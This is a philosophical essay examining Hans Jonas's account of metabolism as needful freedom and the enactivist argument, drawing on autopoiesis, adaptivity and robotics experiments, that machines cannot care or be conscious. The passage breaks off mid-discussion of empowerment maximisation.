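# Hans Jonas on metabolism and selfhood, and the enactivist argument that machines cannot care or be conscious

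## Jonas on the living cell and the self-steering torpedo

Whether anything can matter to a machine is a question in both the philosophy of mind and the philosophy of biology. Few people believe that a thermostat would mind failing to keep a room warm, even if they say it is trying to. If this is because the thermostat is too simple, a more complex machine might mind. The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) held instead that a thermostat has nothing to lose, and that making it cleverer would not change this. The enactivists, a school around Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo that explains mind by the self-production and activity of living bodies, built on his work. Some enactivists now use it to argue that computers running programs can neither care nor be conscious.

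Jonas studied under Martin Heidegger, went into exile in Palestine as a Jew and a Zionist, returned to Europe as a soldier in the British army and eventually settled in New York, as Marcos recounts in *The Concept of Organism in the Philosophy of Hans Jonas* (2023). The central thesis of his essay collection *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) is that an organism must keep remaking itself to exist, and that this makes it a needy and free self for which things matter.

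People often don't distinguish concern, agency and consciousness in ordinary talk. In this debate, concern means a system's own stake in what happens to it, so that events are good or bad for it. Agency is the capacity to act on one's surroundings in pursuit of a goal, and consciousness is felt experience. A program that books flights has agency in at least a thin sense, whether or not it feels anything and whether or not a failed booking is bad for it. A patient under deep anaesthesia feels nothing and does nothing, yet has a great deal at stake. A purpose is derived if it comes from outside the system, as a corkscrew's purpose comes from its designer and user, and intrinsic if it belongs to the system itself, like a thirsty person's purpose of drinking.

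### What a cell has to do

A pebble stays the same pebble without doing anything, because its matter sits still or moves along a continuous path. Jonas wrote to his wife from the war in February 1944 that the identity of a living being is "its own incessant production" (*Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*). A cell takes in molecules, builds them into membranes and enzymes, breaks these down and expels the remains. This is metabolism, the constant exchange of matter and energy by which an organism rebuilds its own body. The organism's form, the way it organises the matter passing through it, lasts through the exchange. Jonas calls the form's independence of any particular matter "freedom", by which he does not mean choice. Marcos lists his use of the word for organisms among the points open to criticism.

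In 1954 a magazine article called "The Fleeting Flesh" told American readers that the human body exchanges 98% of its atoms every year, as Dheur and Saupe recall in *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* (2019). Jonas worried about the matter that is not exchanged. In a short appendix he granted that DNA, which controls the metabolism of the rest of the cell, takes no part in the exchange, and that the nerve cells of higher animals are never renewed. If so, an organism contains fixed matter that could settle its identity much as the pebble's matter does.

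Dheur and Saupe, a molecular biologist and a geneticist, think he conceded too much. Cells attach small chemical groups to their DNA, wear down and rebuild the ends of their chromosomes, and copy the DNA of their mitochondria between divisions. Adult humans also grow about 700 new neurons a day in the hippocampus, an estimate researchers made by dating the radioactive carbon that atmospheric bomb tests had left in the cells' DNA. The adult roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, however, replaces none of its 959 cells outside the germ line. Even so, a cell that lasts a lifetime exchanges most of its molecules, and Jonas's argument requires only that this turnover be indispensable, even if some molecules are never replaced.

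A living cell can replace the matter it is made of, and it must keep doing so or cease to exist. It therefore doesn't depend on any particular matter, but it always needs more. Jonas calls this relation to matter "needful freedom."

A candle flame also keeps its shape while wax vapour and air stream through it. Jonas was aware of the comparison, but he thought an organism differs because it holds its form together by its own activity. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, leave open whether flames and tornadoes maintain themselves in some minimal sense. Following Di Paolo and his colleagues, they add that nothing so far indicates that such things can regulate how they interact with their surroundings. A flame, for example, burns whatever wax reaches it and goes out when none does.

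Jonas moves from need to concern. A cell's existence is an activity that can fail, so its existence is always at issue. He took the idea from Heidegger, who had described human existence as "care", a way of being for which its own being is at stake. Jonas complained that Heidegger never traced care back to the body and its need for nourishment, and Jonas extended care to everything that metabolises. Where there is concern, there is also a self. The organism draws a boundary between what it is and what it is not, and carries on its metabolic exchange across that boundary. In the same 1944 letter, Jonas describes a microbe bumping into a foreign body. The microbe approaches or withdraws, accepts or rejects, and in doing so distinguishes itself from the world around it.

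Jonas's move from metabolism to concern is contestable. Cells replace their matter and die if they stop, which is plain biology, but the claim that their survival *matters to them* is an interpretation, and Jonas knew that no chemical analysis would establish it. In "Is God a Mathematician?", the central essay of the book, he imagines a god who knows the world only as mathematical physics describes it. This god could follow every particle into the cell and out again. He would see the cell as a place where many trajectories cross for a time, and its apparent unity as a convenient fiction. He would miss what Jonas calls the point of life, "its being self-centered individuality". People do not miss it, because they are living bodies themselves and have what he calls "inside knowledge". Jonas concludes that "life can be known only by life". Critics who accuse him of projecting human experience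 onto cells object to this step.

The thought experiment shows at most that a description in terms of particles leaves something out. Jonas needs a further premise to show that the missing thing is present in a microbe, and not only in the human observing it. He draws that premise from evolution. Since humans descend from simpler organisms by small steps, he thinks it implausible that purpose appeared in humans from nowhere. This shifts the burden of proof to those who make humans the exception, though purpose could still have first appeared late in a gradual history.

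Animals extend the same relation over distance and time. A root touches what it absorbs, but an animal has to perceive its food from a distance and move towards it. In his review *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, Di Paolo writes that emotion has to span the interval between need and satisfaction. Desire keeps the animal going towards a goal it has not reached, and fear keeps it away from danger.

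### Why petrol is not food

Jonas argues that treating metabolism as combustion mistakes it for a way of generating power. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* (2013) presents this as a reply to Descartes, who took animals to be automata. It also answers the objection that engines need things too, since a car stops without petrol.

For Jonas, the comparison between an organism and an engine fails at the decisive point. Petrol drives the pistons and leaves as exhaust without becoming part of the engine, so running out of fuel stops the engine but leaves it intact. Food also supplies energy, but it is also the material from which the organism builds and rebuilds the parts that digest it, so without food the organism ceases to exist. An engine that worked this way would have to turn its petrol into new cylinders while running, and would fall apart if it stopped.

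One could build a machine that repairs itself with material it takes in, and the contrast between petrol and food does not rule this out. The argument is about the machines people had at the time, and how well it applies to a new machine depends on how that machine is made.

### The torpedo and the pilot

A more serious rival, cybernetics, appeared in the 1940s. This study of control and communication in animals and machines sought to explain purpose in mechanical terms. Its central idea was negative feedback, in which a device measures how far its state is from a set state and acts to reduce the difference. For example, if a homing torpedo's sensors detect the target to the left, the rudder turns it left, and the correction shrinks as the torpedo lines up with the target.

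The founding paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), came out of war work. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow had been trying to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they proposed in the paper that purposeful behaviour, in animals and machines alike, is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. On this definition, a target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, because it does not correct itself towards any final state.

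Jonas took the proposal seriously. He wrote that, if it worked, it would give the first single scheme for matter and mind since Aristotle. He published his critique in 1953 and reprinted it in the book. Sachs reconstructs the critique in a draft paper, *Naturalized Teleology* (2022), and takes its central charge to be that cybernetics has no concept of need, concern or interest.

One of the cyberneticists' examples was a patient with damage to the cerebellum. When he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets near, and the water spills. A machine with badly damped feedback overshoots in the same way, which suggests that the two kinds of control have something in common. The comparison may well be good neurology, but the patient wants the water as much as a healthy man does. The damage impairs his ability to carry out his purpose and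 leaves the purpose itself intact. Feedback therefore explains how someone reaches a goal, but doesn't explain his having one.

Jonas uses the torpedo to make the same point from the machine's side. Suppose a human pilot steers it, watching the target and correcting the course. The purpose is plainly his, since he can change his mind or walk away and take the purpose with him. A regulator that links the sensors to the rudder could then replace him and steer equally well. Jonas doesn't find the purpose in any of the torpedo's parts, including the regulator, because each part taken by itself only runs down, as physical things do when nothing restores them. He also doesn't think the torpedo as a whole acquires a purpose when the pilot leaves, since it goes on carrying out what somebody else wants.

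Jonas describes the difference as one between "serving a purpose" and "having purpose". He objects that the cyberneticists' behavioural definition misses this difference, the only one between the two cases, because the torpedo behaves the same with the pilot and without him. To have a purpose, the torpedo would need a stake in the outcome. Jonas concludes that it has none because a feedback machine exists whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism has to keep going to exist at all.

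### Neurons and frozen embryos

Finding no purpose in the parts does not show that the whole has none, because by the same reasoning the patient would have no purpose either. A search through the patient's brain would find no neuron that wants water. Left to itself, each neuron would also run down as it used up its energy and its ions leaked away.

In his best reply, Jonas drops the inventory of parts and asks how the parts come to form a whole. He holds that a stone or a torpedo is an aggregate, in which each part is what it is regardless of the others, while an organism makes itself a whole through its own activity. Hverven and Netland stress that he regards this individuality as real, not as something the observer reads into it. A torpedo's rudder and sensor can lie on separate shelves for years, and neither makes or repairs the other. In an animal, neurons depend on what the blood brings,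 the heart pumps the blood, and the heart needs oxygen from the lungs, which the brain stem keeps working.

Recent theoretical biology has a more exact version of this, which Sachs calls the organisational approach. On this approach, an organism is open to energy and matter but closed in its organisation, meaning that the structures that channel these flows maintain one another and thereby the whole. An artery directs the blood, for example, and the cells of its wall depend on what the blood delivers. Such a system has to keep taking in energy to hold its structures together, and in that plain sense it needs something. The torpedo's feedback loop is also circular, but it steers the torpedo and does not produce it.

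I think this is the right answer to the objection about neurons, or at least a better one than searching through the parts. But Sachs concludes that the right kind of circular causation explains needful freedom, which Jonas thought impossible, and does so without appeal to the experience of being alive. If so, organisms differ from machines in their organisation, and whether an artefact could be organised in the same way is a question for engineers as well as philosophers.

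Some biological facts count against the claim about rest. Bacterial spores can lie for years with hardly any detectable metabolism and then germinate. Fertility clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where metabolism has almost stopped, and some of these embryos later become children. They look very much like organisms that have been switched off and on again. The claim that this cannot happen remains popular. The psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist writes that organisms have no off switch and that stopping the flow of matter and energy even for an instant would mean immediate death. He quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who compared an animal to a flame because one cannot stop it, inspect the parts and start it again. Frozen embryos refute these claims if they are taken literally.

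Jonas wrote in the letters that when a living being stops producing itself, it sinks back into the condition of mere matter, and that if it ever became something that merely continues, it would cease to be. A frozen embryo merely continues. Read strictly, his wording implies that the embryo has died and that the technician who thaws it creates a new organism, which is hard to believe.

A defender can give a better reply by distinguishing the structure's existence from the activity of living. Metabolism built the frozen embryo, and the embryo can resume metabolism. While frozen, it does nothing to maintain itself and so has no active concern, even if its future depends heavily on whether the freezer fails. Dormancy is also temporary in practice, since the organism accumulates damage that it cannot repair until it wakes, and a spore that never germinates will eventually be lost.

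I think this keeps the main idea but drops the slogan. An organism has to keep going to live, but it can stop for a while without being destroyed. So an off switch does not by itself disqualify a machine. If a machine produced and maintained itself while running, the ability to pause it would make it like the embryo. The torpedo differs from the cell because it does not produce itself even when it is running.

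### From the torpedo to the computer

Later writers turned these considerations into an argument about computers. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

1. Organisms produce themselves, under the constant threat of ceasing to exist.
2. This gives them concern: things are good or bad for them.
3. Consciousness requires such concern.
4. Computers running programs do not produce themselves.
5. So they can neither care nor be conscious.

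Jonas asserts (1) and (2) outright in his analysis of metabolism. He also asserts (4) for the machines he knew, since he finds nothing in an engine or a torpedo that corresponds to the way an organism makes its own body. His successors apply (4) to software.

The matter is less simple with (3), the premise about consciousness. Jonas writes that there is no organism without purpose and no purpose without "inwardness", and in the letters he says that even the microbe feels itself when something touches it. These claims go from life to some degree of inner experience, whereas (3) goes from experience to the concern that living things have. Jonas comes close to (3) when he asks where else inwardness could have begun if not with life, but a rhetorical question about origins is not an argument that nothing else could ever have it. What he means by concern is also disputed. Hverven and Netland point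 out that in the tradition he was trained in, the word usually means a practical engagement that need not be conscious. On that reading, a bacterium may have concern without feeling anything, and getting from concern to consciousness requires a separate account of what has to be added.

Of the conclusion, then, Jonas holds the half about caring, with feedback machines in mind. The half about conscious computers depends on (3).

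Even the half about caring does not follow from the premises. If self-production gives organisms concern, something else might still give concern to a system that does not produce itself. Ruling this out would require strengthening (2) to the claim that *only* self-production under threat gives concern. The analysis of the cell cannot establish that, because it covers only one way of having a stake. Di Paolo identified this gap in his review of the book. He noted that Jonas gives a firm argument that metabolism generates value, but only an intuition that new forms of life add values of their own. Until someone explains how values could arise that do not come from metabolism, Di Paolo wrote, it remains to be seen whether a machine could have purposes of its own without a fully metabolising body.

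## How enactivists explain what sugar means to a bacterium

Many bacteria swim towards sugar by rotating long filaments called flagella. The cell swims straight when the flagella turn in step, forming a propeller, and tumbles at random when they fall out of step. A bacterium is too small to compare the sugar at its two ends, so it compares the level now with the level a moment ago. It keeps going while the level rises, and if the level falls, it tumbles until it finds a direction in which the level rises again. Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, notes that bacteria can detect about fifty chemicals in this way, swimming towards sugars and amino acids and away from acids and heavy metals.

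A homing torpedo also corrects its course, but Jonas, in his 1953 critique, denied that it had any purpose of its own. Enactivists want to explain, in terms a biologist could use, what the bacterium has that the torpedo lacks.

### A network that makes itself

Enactivists start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed in Santiago in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that keep it running, and those components also mark it off as a unit in space. In the bacterium, enzymes turn sugar and other nutrients into new enzymes and new membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their products from drifting apart in the water, so they stay close enough to react. The definition doesn't require carbon or DNA, so it leaves open what such a system has to be made of.

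A candle flame partly sustains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and the burning regenerates some of the short-lived molecules that drive it. But the flame makes neither its wax nor its wick, and it builds no boundary, since its edge is just where fuel meets oxygen. A cell makes its own membrane, which lets some molecules through and keeps others out. A soap bubble has an inside, but it also falls short of a cell because no process within it makes the film.

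### From self-production to a point of view

Maturana and Varela at first kept purposes out of their theory and held that value existed only for an observer describing the cell. Varela later changed his mind, and *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) uses Jonas to explain why. Kant had held that people cannot make sense of organisms without thinking of them as purposive. He treated this as a fact about human judgement, whereas Weber and Varela argue that the purpose is in the organism.

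The enactivist argument starts where Jonas's does, with a cell that stays an individual only as long as it keeps producing itself. Everything the cell does, and everything that happens to it, therefore affects whether self-production continues. An outside event matters to the cell only because of this effect, which gives the event one of two values, something to approach or something to avoid. Weber and Varela accordingly distinguish the cell's environment, which is the physical impacts on it, from its world, which is those impacts as they matter for its survival. Sugar can be part of the environment of a grain of sand or a bacterium, but it is food only in the bacterium's world. Varela had written in 1991 that there is "no food significance in sucrose" until a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going.

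It is hard to dispute that food is relative to an eater. But this doesn't show that the eater has a point of view, since a key also opens one lock and not another, and nobody credits the lock with a point of view. Thompson replies that sugar's status as food depends on the cell as an individual that acts as a unit and keeps itself in existence, and not only on how sugar binds to molecules in the membrane. This does distinguish the cell from the lock, which doesn't fall apart without a key, and it supplies a standard by which events help or harm the cell. Weber and Varela claim more than this. They call self-production "already and inevitably a self-affirmation" and describe life as subjective "in the strong sense of the word", but they rely on the word "inevitably" where one would expect a further argument.

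Evan Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) developed the idea into a general theory, the continuity of life and mind. According to this theory, the concepts that explain what a living thing is, such as individuality, agency and value, also explain what a mind is. A bacterium has them in a much simpler form than a human being does. Thompson counts its swimming as basic cognition, by which he means behavior governed by the norm of the system's own continued existence. Cognition of this kind doesn't require the cell to have an internal picture of where the sugar is.

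In the book, Thompson also adopts Jonas's claim that life can be known only by life, in a more careful form. He treats it as a claim about what an observer needs in order to recognise an organism at all, rather than an inference that the bacterium must feel as people do because it behaves a little like them.

### Why more sugar is better

In 2005 Di Paolo pointed out a gap in the argument from self-production. Autopoiesis is all or nothing, because a system either produces itself or it doesn't. In his example, a body falling off a cliff goes on producing itself as it did at the top, so in terms of autopoiesis nothing is wrong until it hits the ground.

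A starving bacterium still repairs its membrane and replaces its enzymes while its reserves last, so it is exactly as autopoietic as a well-fed one. The definition of autopoiesis separates the living from the dead, but it does not distinguish better from worse states among the living. It therefore cannot explain why more sugar is better than less, or why the cell should change direction while it still has plenty.

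Chemists have made tiny vesicles that show the gap in practice. The vesicles produce their own membrane and can repair a rupture in it. Thompson points out that they have no metabolism inside and no way of adjusting to their surroundings. They survive some disturbances and not others, but they do nothing about one that is approaching.

According to Di Paolo, they lack adaptivity. Any self-producing system has limits beyond which it can no longer keep itself going, which he calls its boundary of viability. By his definition, an adaptive system, at least in some circumstances, distinguishes changes that are taking it towards the boundary from changes that are taking it away, and responds to them differently. As a result, it turns the dangerous changes into safer ones, or at least weakens them, before it reaches the boundary. The system need not succeed every time, but it has to respond to the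 direction in which it is heading, and that response has to cause the improvement.

When the bacterium swims out of a sugary patch, it is still far from starving. It registers that the sugar is falling, which meets the first part of the definition. It then tumbles and sets off again until the sugar rises, which meets the second. Conditions can now be better or worse by degrees, with rising sugar better for the cell than falling sugar, and both better than a heavy metal. Enactivists say that an organism is sense-making when it treats its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation.

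Di Paolo also uses adaptivity to define agency. In his sense, an agent is a self-produced unit that actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings in order to stay viable. A bacterium that gets too hot adapts by making proteins that help its damaged proteins refold, but this adjustment takes place inside the cell. When the bacterium swims up a gradient, it changes what it will meet next. The torpedo also regulates its relation to a target, but its rudder and sensors do not depend on its success, whereas the bacterium regulates the supply of the matter from which it makes its own sensors and flagella.

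In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that mutants of *Escherichia coli* that could not metabolise the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Normal cells also swam towards some chemicals they could hardly use. The receptors evidently respond to the molecule whether or not it benefits the cell. They track a sign of improvement that is usually reliable because bacteria that followed it left more descendants. A critic could therefore say that natural selection set the standard, much as an engineer sets the torpedo's, and that the standard depends little on the cell's present self-production.

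Enactivists can partly answer this with swimming that depends on metabolism, which Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo modelled in 2010. In their model, the cell steers by how well its own metabolism is working, so a sugar it could not use would not attract it. This fits Di Paolo's definition much better than the behaviour of the galactose mutants does. Even so, the swimming can look the same in both cases, which suggests that one has to check the mechanism before calling behaviour sense-making.

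Di Paolo's correction also changes the argument about computers. The argument's first step, that organisms produce themselves under threat, now has an exact meaning. Its second step, that this gives them concern, no longer holds as stated, because the vesicles produce themselves but have no concern. Concern requires adaptivity as well as self-production.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

Some philosophers who admire autopoietic theory think even the amended step goes too far. In *Living Systems* (2015), Villalobos and Ward defend the theory in its original form. On that version, biologists should explain life with the same assumptions they use for any other natural phenomenon, and therefore without goals or purposes. Sugar binds to receptors, the receptors alter the rotation of the flagella, and the cell ends up where there is more sugar. If this fully explains the swimming, then the observer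 has added the judgment that more sugar is "better" for the cell.

Villalobos and Ward (2016), in *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, trace the addition to what they call enactivism's "Jonasian turn". They object that Jonas infers what all organisms have from what human beings find in their own experience. They argue that enactivists should either give up this inference or describe a kind of science in which anthropomorphism is acceptable.

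Hverven and Netland think this misreads both science and Jonas. They argue that physicists stopped looking for purposes in nature because their method excludes them, so physics can't show that purposes are absent. They also argue that anyone who denies that there are purposes anywhere is trying to convince somebody, which is itself a purpose. This second argument works against a critic who denies purpose altogether, but it doesn't show that a bacterium has any, because Villalobos and Ward can grant that people have purposes.

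Their more interesting reply is about how people recognise life. In *Organism and Freedom*, a manuscript that publishers rejected and that appeared only in 2016, Jonas describes someone who finds a lizard by the roadside and tickles it with a stalk of grass to see whether it is alive. The person does this without first finding a purpose in themselves and then lending it to the lizard. In a later essay Jonas even says that people come to know their own minds only through acquaintance with others. Hverven and Netland conclude that he starts from encounters with living things, but they admit that he is inconsistent. A few pages after the lizard, he writes that we know sensation only "from within".

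Watching bacteria is a weak guide to whether they have purposes, because even a strong impression of purpose can be wrong. Under a microscope, a swimming cell looks as if it is searching for something, but people also see purpose in moving shapes. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and nearly all the viewers described the shapes as characters chasing and fighting one another.

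Jonas can also be read as arguing from metabolism and relying less on human experience. To metabolise, an organism must keep acting, and it must take in some things and keep out others. Jonas thinks it could not select in this way unless things affected it. On this reading, understanding metabolism as something an organism does requires assuming a self that does it, so it would be contradictory to call a bacterium a metabolising organism and deny that it has a self.

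This is a better argument than projection, but it proves less than Jonas wanted. It may show what people must assume to think of a cell as an organism. Biochemists can still describe every reaction without that assumption, and a sieve selects without being affected in any interesting sense. Jonas also doesn't explain how the self comes about. Theories of autopoiesis and adaptivity offer an explanation that doesn't appeal to human experience. They identify the self with the network that produces and regulates itself.

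An enactivist who relies on that explanation can largely avoid the charge of anthropomorphism. Calling sugar good for the bacterium then means that sugar helps the cell keep producing itself, and that the cell regulates its behaviour accordingly. Villalobos and Ward may still dislike the word "good", but both claims are ordinary biology. However, concern in this sense no longer suggests that the bacterium feels anything.

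### Whether the bacterium feels anything

In 1987, Varela told the Dalai Lama that an amoeba distinguishes between what it likes and what it doesn't, and that "in that sense" it is sentient. He added that there was "no consciousness of pain or pleasure". These remarks are consistent only if sentience means sensitivity. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) instead uses "sentience" to mean the capacity to have feelings, which may be pleasant, unpleasant or perhaps neutral. He then asks whether sense-making implies sentience.

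The enactive argument that a bacterium feels would go like this. A self-producing, adaptive system makes sense of its surroundings, which involves being drawn to some things and repelled by others. Being drawn or repelled involves feeling, so every living thing feels. Thompson accepts the first step but thinks the problem arises with attraction and repulsion. In people these come with feeling, but that doesn't show that they do in bacteria. Responding to what helps or harms one's survival doesn't entail that the response is pleasant or unpleasant. Nor does feeling help explain the bacterium's swimming, as far as anyone can tell, since its receptors and flagella seem to account for it.

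He also sees a difficulty in how general the enactive concepts are. A cell is a sense-maker because its processes sustain one another and would run down without that support. An immune system or an ant colony may well be organised in the same way, and few people think that a colony feels anything beyond what its ants feel. If all organisms do feel, something else about them must explain it.

The psychologist Arthur Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška have tried to supply the missing evidence. They argue that the first cells could not have behaved flexibly without feeling, and point out that anaesthetics make even single-celled paramecia unresponsive. But anaesthetics act on cells in many ways, so this unresponsiveness doesn't show that paramecia had feelings to lose. And whether flexible behaviour requires feeling is the question in dispute.

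The evolutionary theorists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka hold that life is not enough for consciousness. A cell can have systems that signal a departure from its normal state and trigger a response that relieves the stress, and they see no reason why this should require feeling. They call the assumption that it does "an axiom, not an argument". They also note that people and animals evaluate stimuli and coordinate movements without being conscious of doing so. Their marker for consciousness is a kind of open-ended learning, in which an animal can learn the value of new combinations of stimuli and build on what it has learned. This kind of learning requires a nervous system, which a bacterium doesn't have.

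Thompson disagrees with part of this. He argues that unconscious posture control happens in an animal that is conscious, so it is weak evidence about a creature whose whole life is swimming and tumbling. He also thinks an axiom can be justified if it leads to good research. In *Mind in Life* he tentatively restricted feeling to animals with nervous systems, but he no longer finds his reasons compelling. He concludes that neither side has given a convincing argument. That seems right for the bacterium, though the burden of proof is on those who say it feels, because they are adding something to an explanation that works without it.

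None of this refutes the third step of the argument about computers, that consciousness requires concern. Bacteria that have concern and feel nothing would show only that concern is not enough for consciousness, and it could still be necessary. Thompson even grants a point in favour of the third step, that feeling things as pleasant or unpleasant makes them matter to a creature. But this makes feeling itself a source of concern, while the third step requires the kind of concern that comes from self-production. To support that, one would have to show that only something that keeps itself alive could feel pleasure or pain. We can't show this from bacteria, because nobody knows whether they feel anything.

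## Whether a robot can have something at stake

A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. It acts before its supply is gone, like a bacterium swimming out of a patch where the sugar is thinning. If a chair blocks the dock, the vacuum cleaner runs out of power but will clean again if someone charges it next month, whereas a bacterium that finds no more sugar eventually dies.

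Enactivists think this is why only the bacterium has concern. But the bacterium differs from the vacuum cleaner in its chemistry as well as its organisation, meaning the way its processes keep one another going. If concern needs the chemistry, no machine made of motors and batteries can have anything at stake. A robot could have concern if only the organisation is needed, provided someone can build a robot with that organisation.

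Varela left room for such a robot. In the late 1970s he complained that people were calling even social institutions autopoietic, and he introduced a wider notion, autonomy, that also covers systems that do not make their own molecules. A system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another to keep going and together form a recognisable unit. Varela counted the nervous system and the immune system as examples.

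### A robot with a hunger signal

From the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks and other roboticists stopped giving robots detailed internal maps and instead coupled their sensors closely to their motors, so that the robots could respond to the world as they found it. Some of them thought this also settled what a robot's internal states mean, since everything it did was now grounded in its own sensing and moving. Froese and Ziemke reply in *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009) that a system needs a loop between sensors and motors to have goals of its own, but that the loop is not enough. Jonas's torpedo had such a loop but, in his view, no goals of its own.

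The roboticist Domenico Parisi tried to give a robot motives by adding two inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst, which changed how it behaved. Froese and Ziemke think that saying this robot wants to drink is a metaphor at best. The inputs make the path from sensors to motors more complicated, but only an observer takes them to mean hunger and thirst, and the robot would have behaved the same way if Parisi had labelled them "red" and "blue".

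This proves less than it seems to, because human hunger also depends on signals, and relabelling a hormone would not change anyone's appetite. The difference must be in what the signal is connected to. A person's hunger tracks the state of a body that breaks down without food, and the neurons that carry the signal are part of that body. Nothing in Parisi's robot breaks down without food or water. Connecting the input to a real battery would reduce the difference slightly, since the signal would then track something the robot uses, but the robot would still be intact when the battery ran out.

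Froese and Ziemke follow Jonas in describing a robot's existence as "being by being" and an organism's as "being by doing". From this they derive two requirements for an artificial system to have a point of view. The system must generate its own identity under the threat of breakdown, which is autonomy in Varela's sense. It must also be adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, avoiding the limits of its viability.

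Those limits have to come from the system itself. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart proposed that a robot moving around on a table could count as cognitive as long as it neither stood still nor fell off. Froese and Ziemke ask what would happen if the experimenter added a rule that the robot must stay on one half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as a failure, although nothing about the robot had changed.

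In a footnote they concede that their main claim, that a meaningful perspective rests on precarious metabolism, does not follow by logical necessity. The claim also doesn't explain why there is something it is like to be an organism. They ask readers to judge it by how coherent a theory it allows. That is a reasonable way to defend a theory, but it gives much weaker grounds for saying what a robot could never have, because an equally coherent theory could ground concern in something else.

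### A robot with its eyes swapped

People who wear goggles that distort their vision stumble at first and then adapt, though natural selection can hardly have prepared them for goggles. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had suggested a general mechanism for this kind of adaptation. Some variables inside an organism have to stay within bounds, and when one goes out of bounds, the organism keeps changing its internal connections until the variable returns.

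*Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) tested the idea on a simulated robot with a light sensor on each side and a small neural network connecting the sensors to the motors. Each neuron had a normal range of firing rates. While its rate stayed in that range, its incoming connections kept their strengths. When it fired too much or too little, a rule changed those strengths until the rate was normal again.

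Di Paolo set the connections and the rules by artificial evolution rather than by hand. In this method, a program tests many controllers, keeps the better ones and varies them. The robots had to approach a series of lights, which appeared at random places and later vanished, while keeping their neurons within the normal range. Their sensors were never swapped while they were evolving.

He then swapped the left and right sensors. A light on the left now registered on the right, and the robots could no longer approach lights. In most cases the swap also drove neurons out of their range, so the connections began to change. After a long period of failure, robots began to approach the lights again, though not every evolved robot did. Robots also recovered from other disruptions, such as a drastic change in the strength of the sensors or motors.

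The rule that rewires the network responds only to firing rates, not to lights. Recovery was possible because evolution had favoured controllers in which steady firing went together with approaching the light. When the robot turned away from the light, the firing became unsteady, and the rewiring continued until the network reached a steady state, by which point the robot was usually approaching lights again.

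This models an organism much better than a hunger input does. Yet in a 2003 paper on robots inspired by organisms, Di Paolo wrote that there is "no sense other than the figurative" in which a robot cares about what it is doing. Froese and Ziemke explain why his own robot is no exception. The normal range of its neurons is imposed from outside, and the link between keeping them steady and reaching the light is largely arbitrary. The network could settle into firing steadily while the robot ignored the lights, and nothing would be wrong by the robot's own standard. A neuron doesn't die when it leaves its range, and a robot that never recovers its sight loses nothing it needs to exist.

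Engineers still work on robots that change their behaviour while operating. Baldini argues in *Online Adaptation of Autonomous Robots* (2026) that such robots would cope better outside factories, where unexpected things happen. That may well be true, but coping better with a task doesn't make the task the robot's own.

### Habits

If all value came from metabolism, it would be hard to explain why smokers care so much about their next cigarette, since smoking is bad for the body. Di Paolo had already complained, in his review of Jonas, that nobody had shown how values could arise from anything other than metabolism, and he came to think that they might arise from habits.

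A habit prompts the behaviour that sustains it and lasts only as long as someone keeps acting on it, much as a path across a lawn grows over when people stop using it. This makes a habit a case of being by doing, although what sustains itself is a pattern of behaviour and not a body. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, asks whether habits could be autonomous identities of a higher kind, beyond the organism's own.

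Matthew Egbert and Xabier Barandiaran built a simulated robot along these lines in 2014. Its controller records how the robot moved in each sensory situation, and the robot tends to move the same way when the situation returns. Each record fades unless the robot revisits the situation. A habit therefore lasts only if it leads the robot back into the situations that renew it. The programmer writes the rules for recording and fading but doesn't choose which habits survive.

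A robot of this kind could also make mistakes by a standard unrelated to survival. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat error as a failure of coordination among patterns of behaviour that depend on one another. They apply this to a well-known mistake. An infant who has repeatedly found a toy in one place sees an adult hide it in another, and still reaches for the first. This does not harm the infant's metabolism, but on their account it is a mistake because the infant's established ways of acting no longer fit its goals.

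Habits come close to meeting the enactivists' conditions. Froese and Ziemke require only that a system generate its identity "at some level of description", which could be the level of behaviour. The adaptivity condition is harder to meet, because a habit that only repeats does not counteract its own decline. A robot would have to detect that it was losing a habit and act to keep it, which a network of connected habits might make possible.

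Even then it is unclear whose stake this would be. When a habit dies out in the 2014 simulation, the robot carries on with other habits, and it is odd to think that the habit itself minds. A smoker's habit, by contrast, belongs to a person who already has a life to lose. The programmer could also remove the danger to the simulated habit by setting the rate of fading to zero, and the robot would go on working. Froese and Ziemke admit that nobody yet knows how to tell when a pattern of behaviour amounts to an autonomous system. Until someone does, habits offer a good account of how a robot could have goals that no designer chose, but it is doubtful that they explain concern.

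### Keeping options open

Another way to avoid giving the robot somebody else's goals is to give it no particular goal. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge propose that it maximise empowerment, a measure of how much its actions could affect what it senses next. If A is the robot's action and S′ is what its sensors then register, empowerment is the maximum of the mutual information I(S′; A) over all ways of choosing A.

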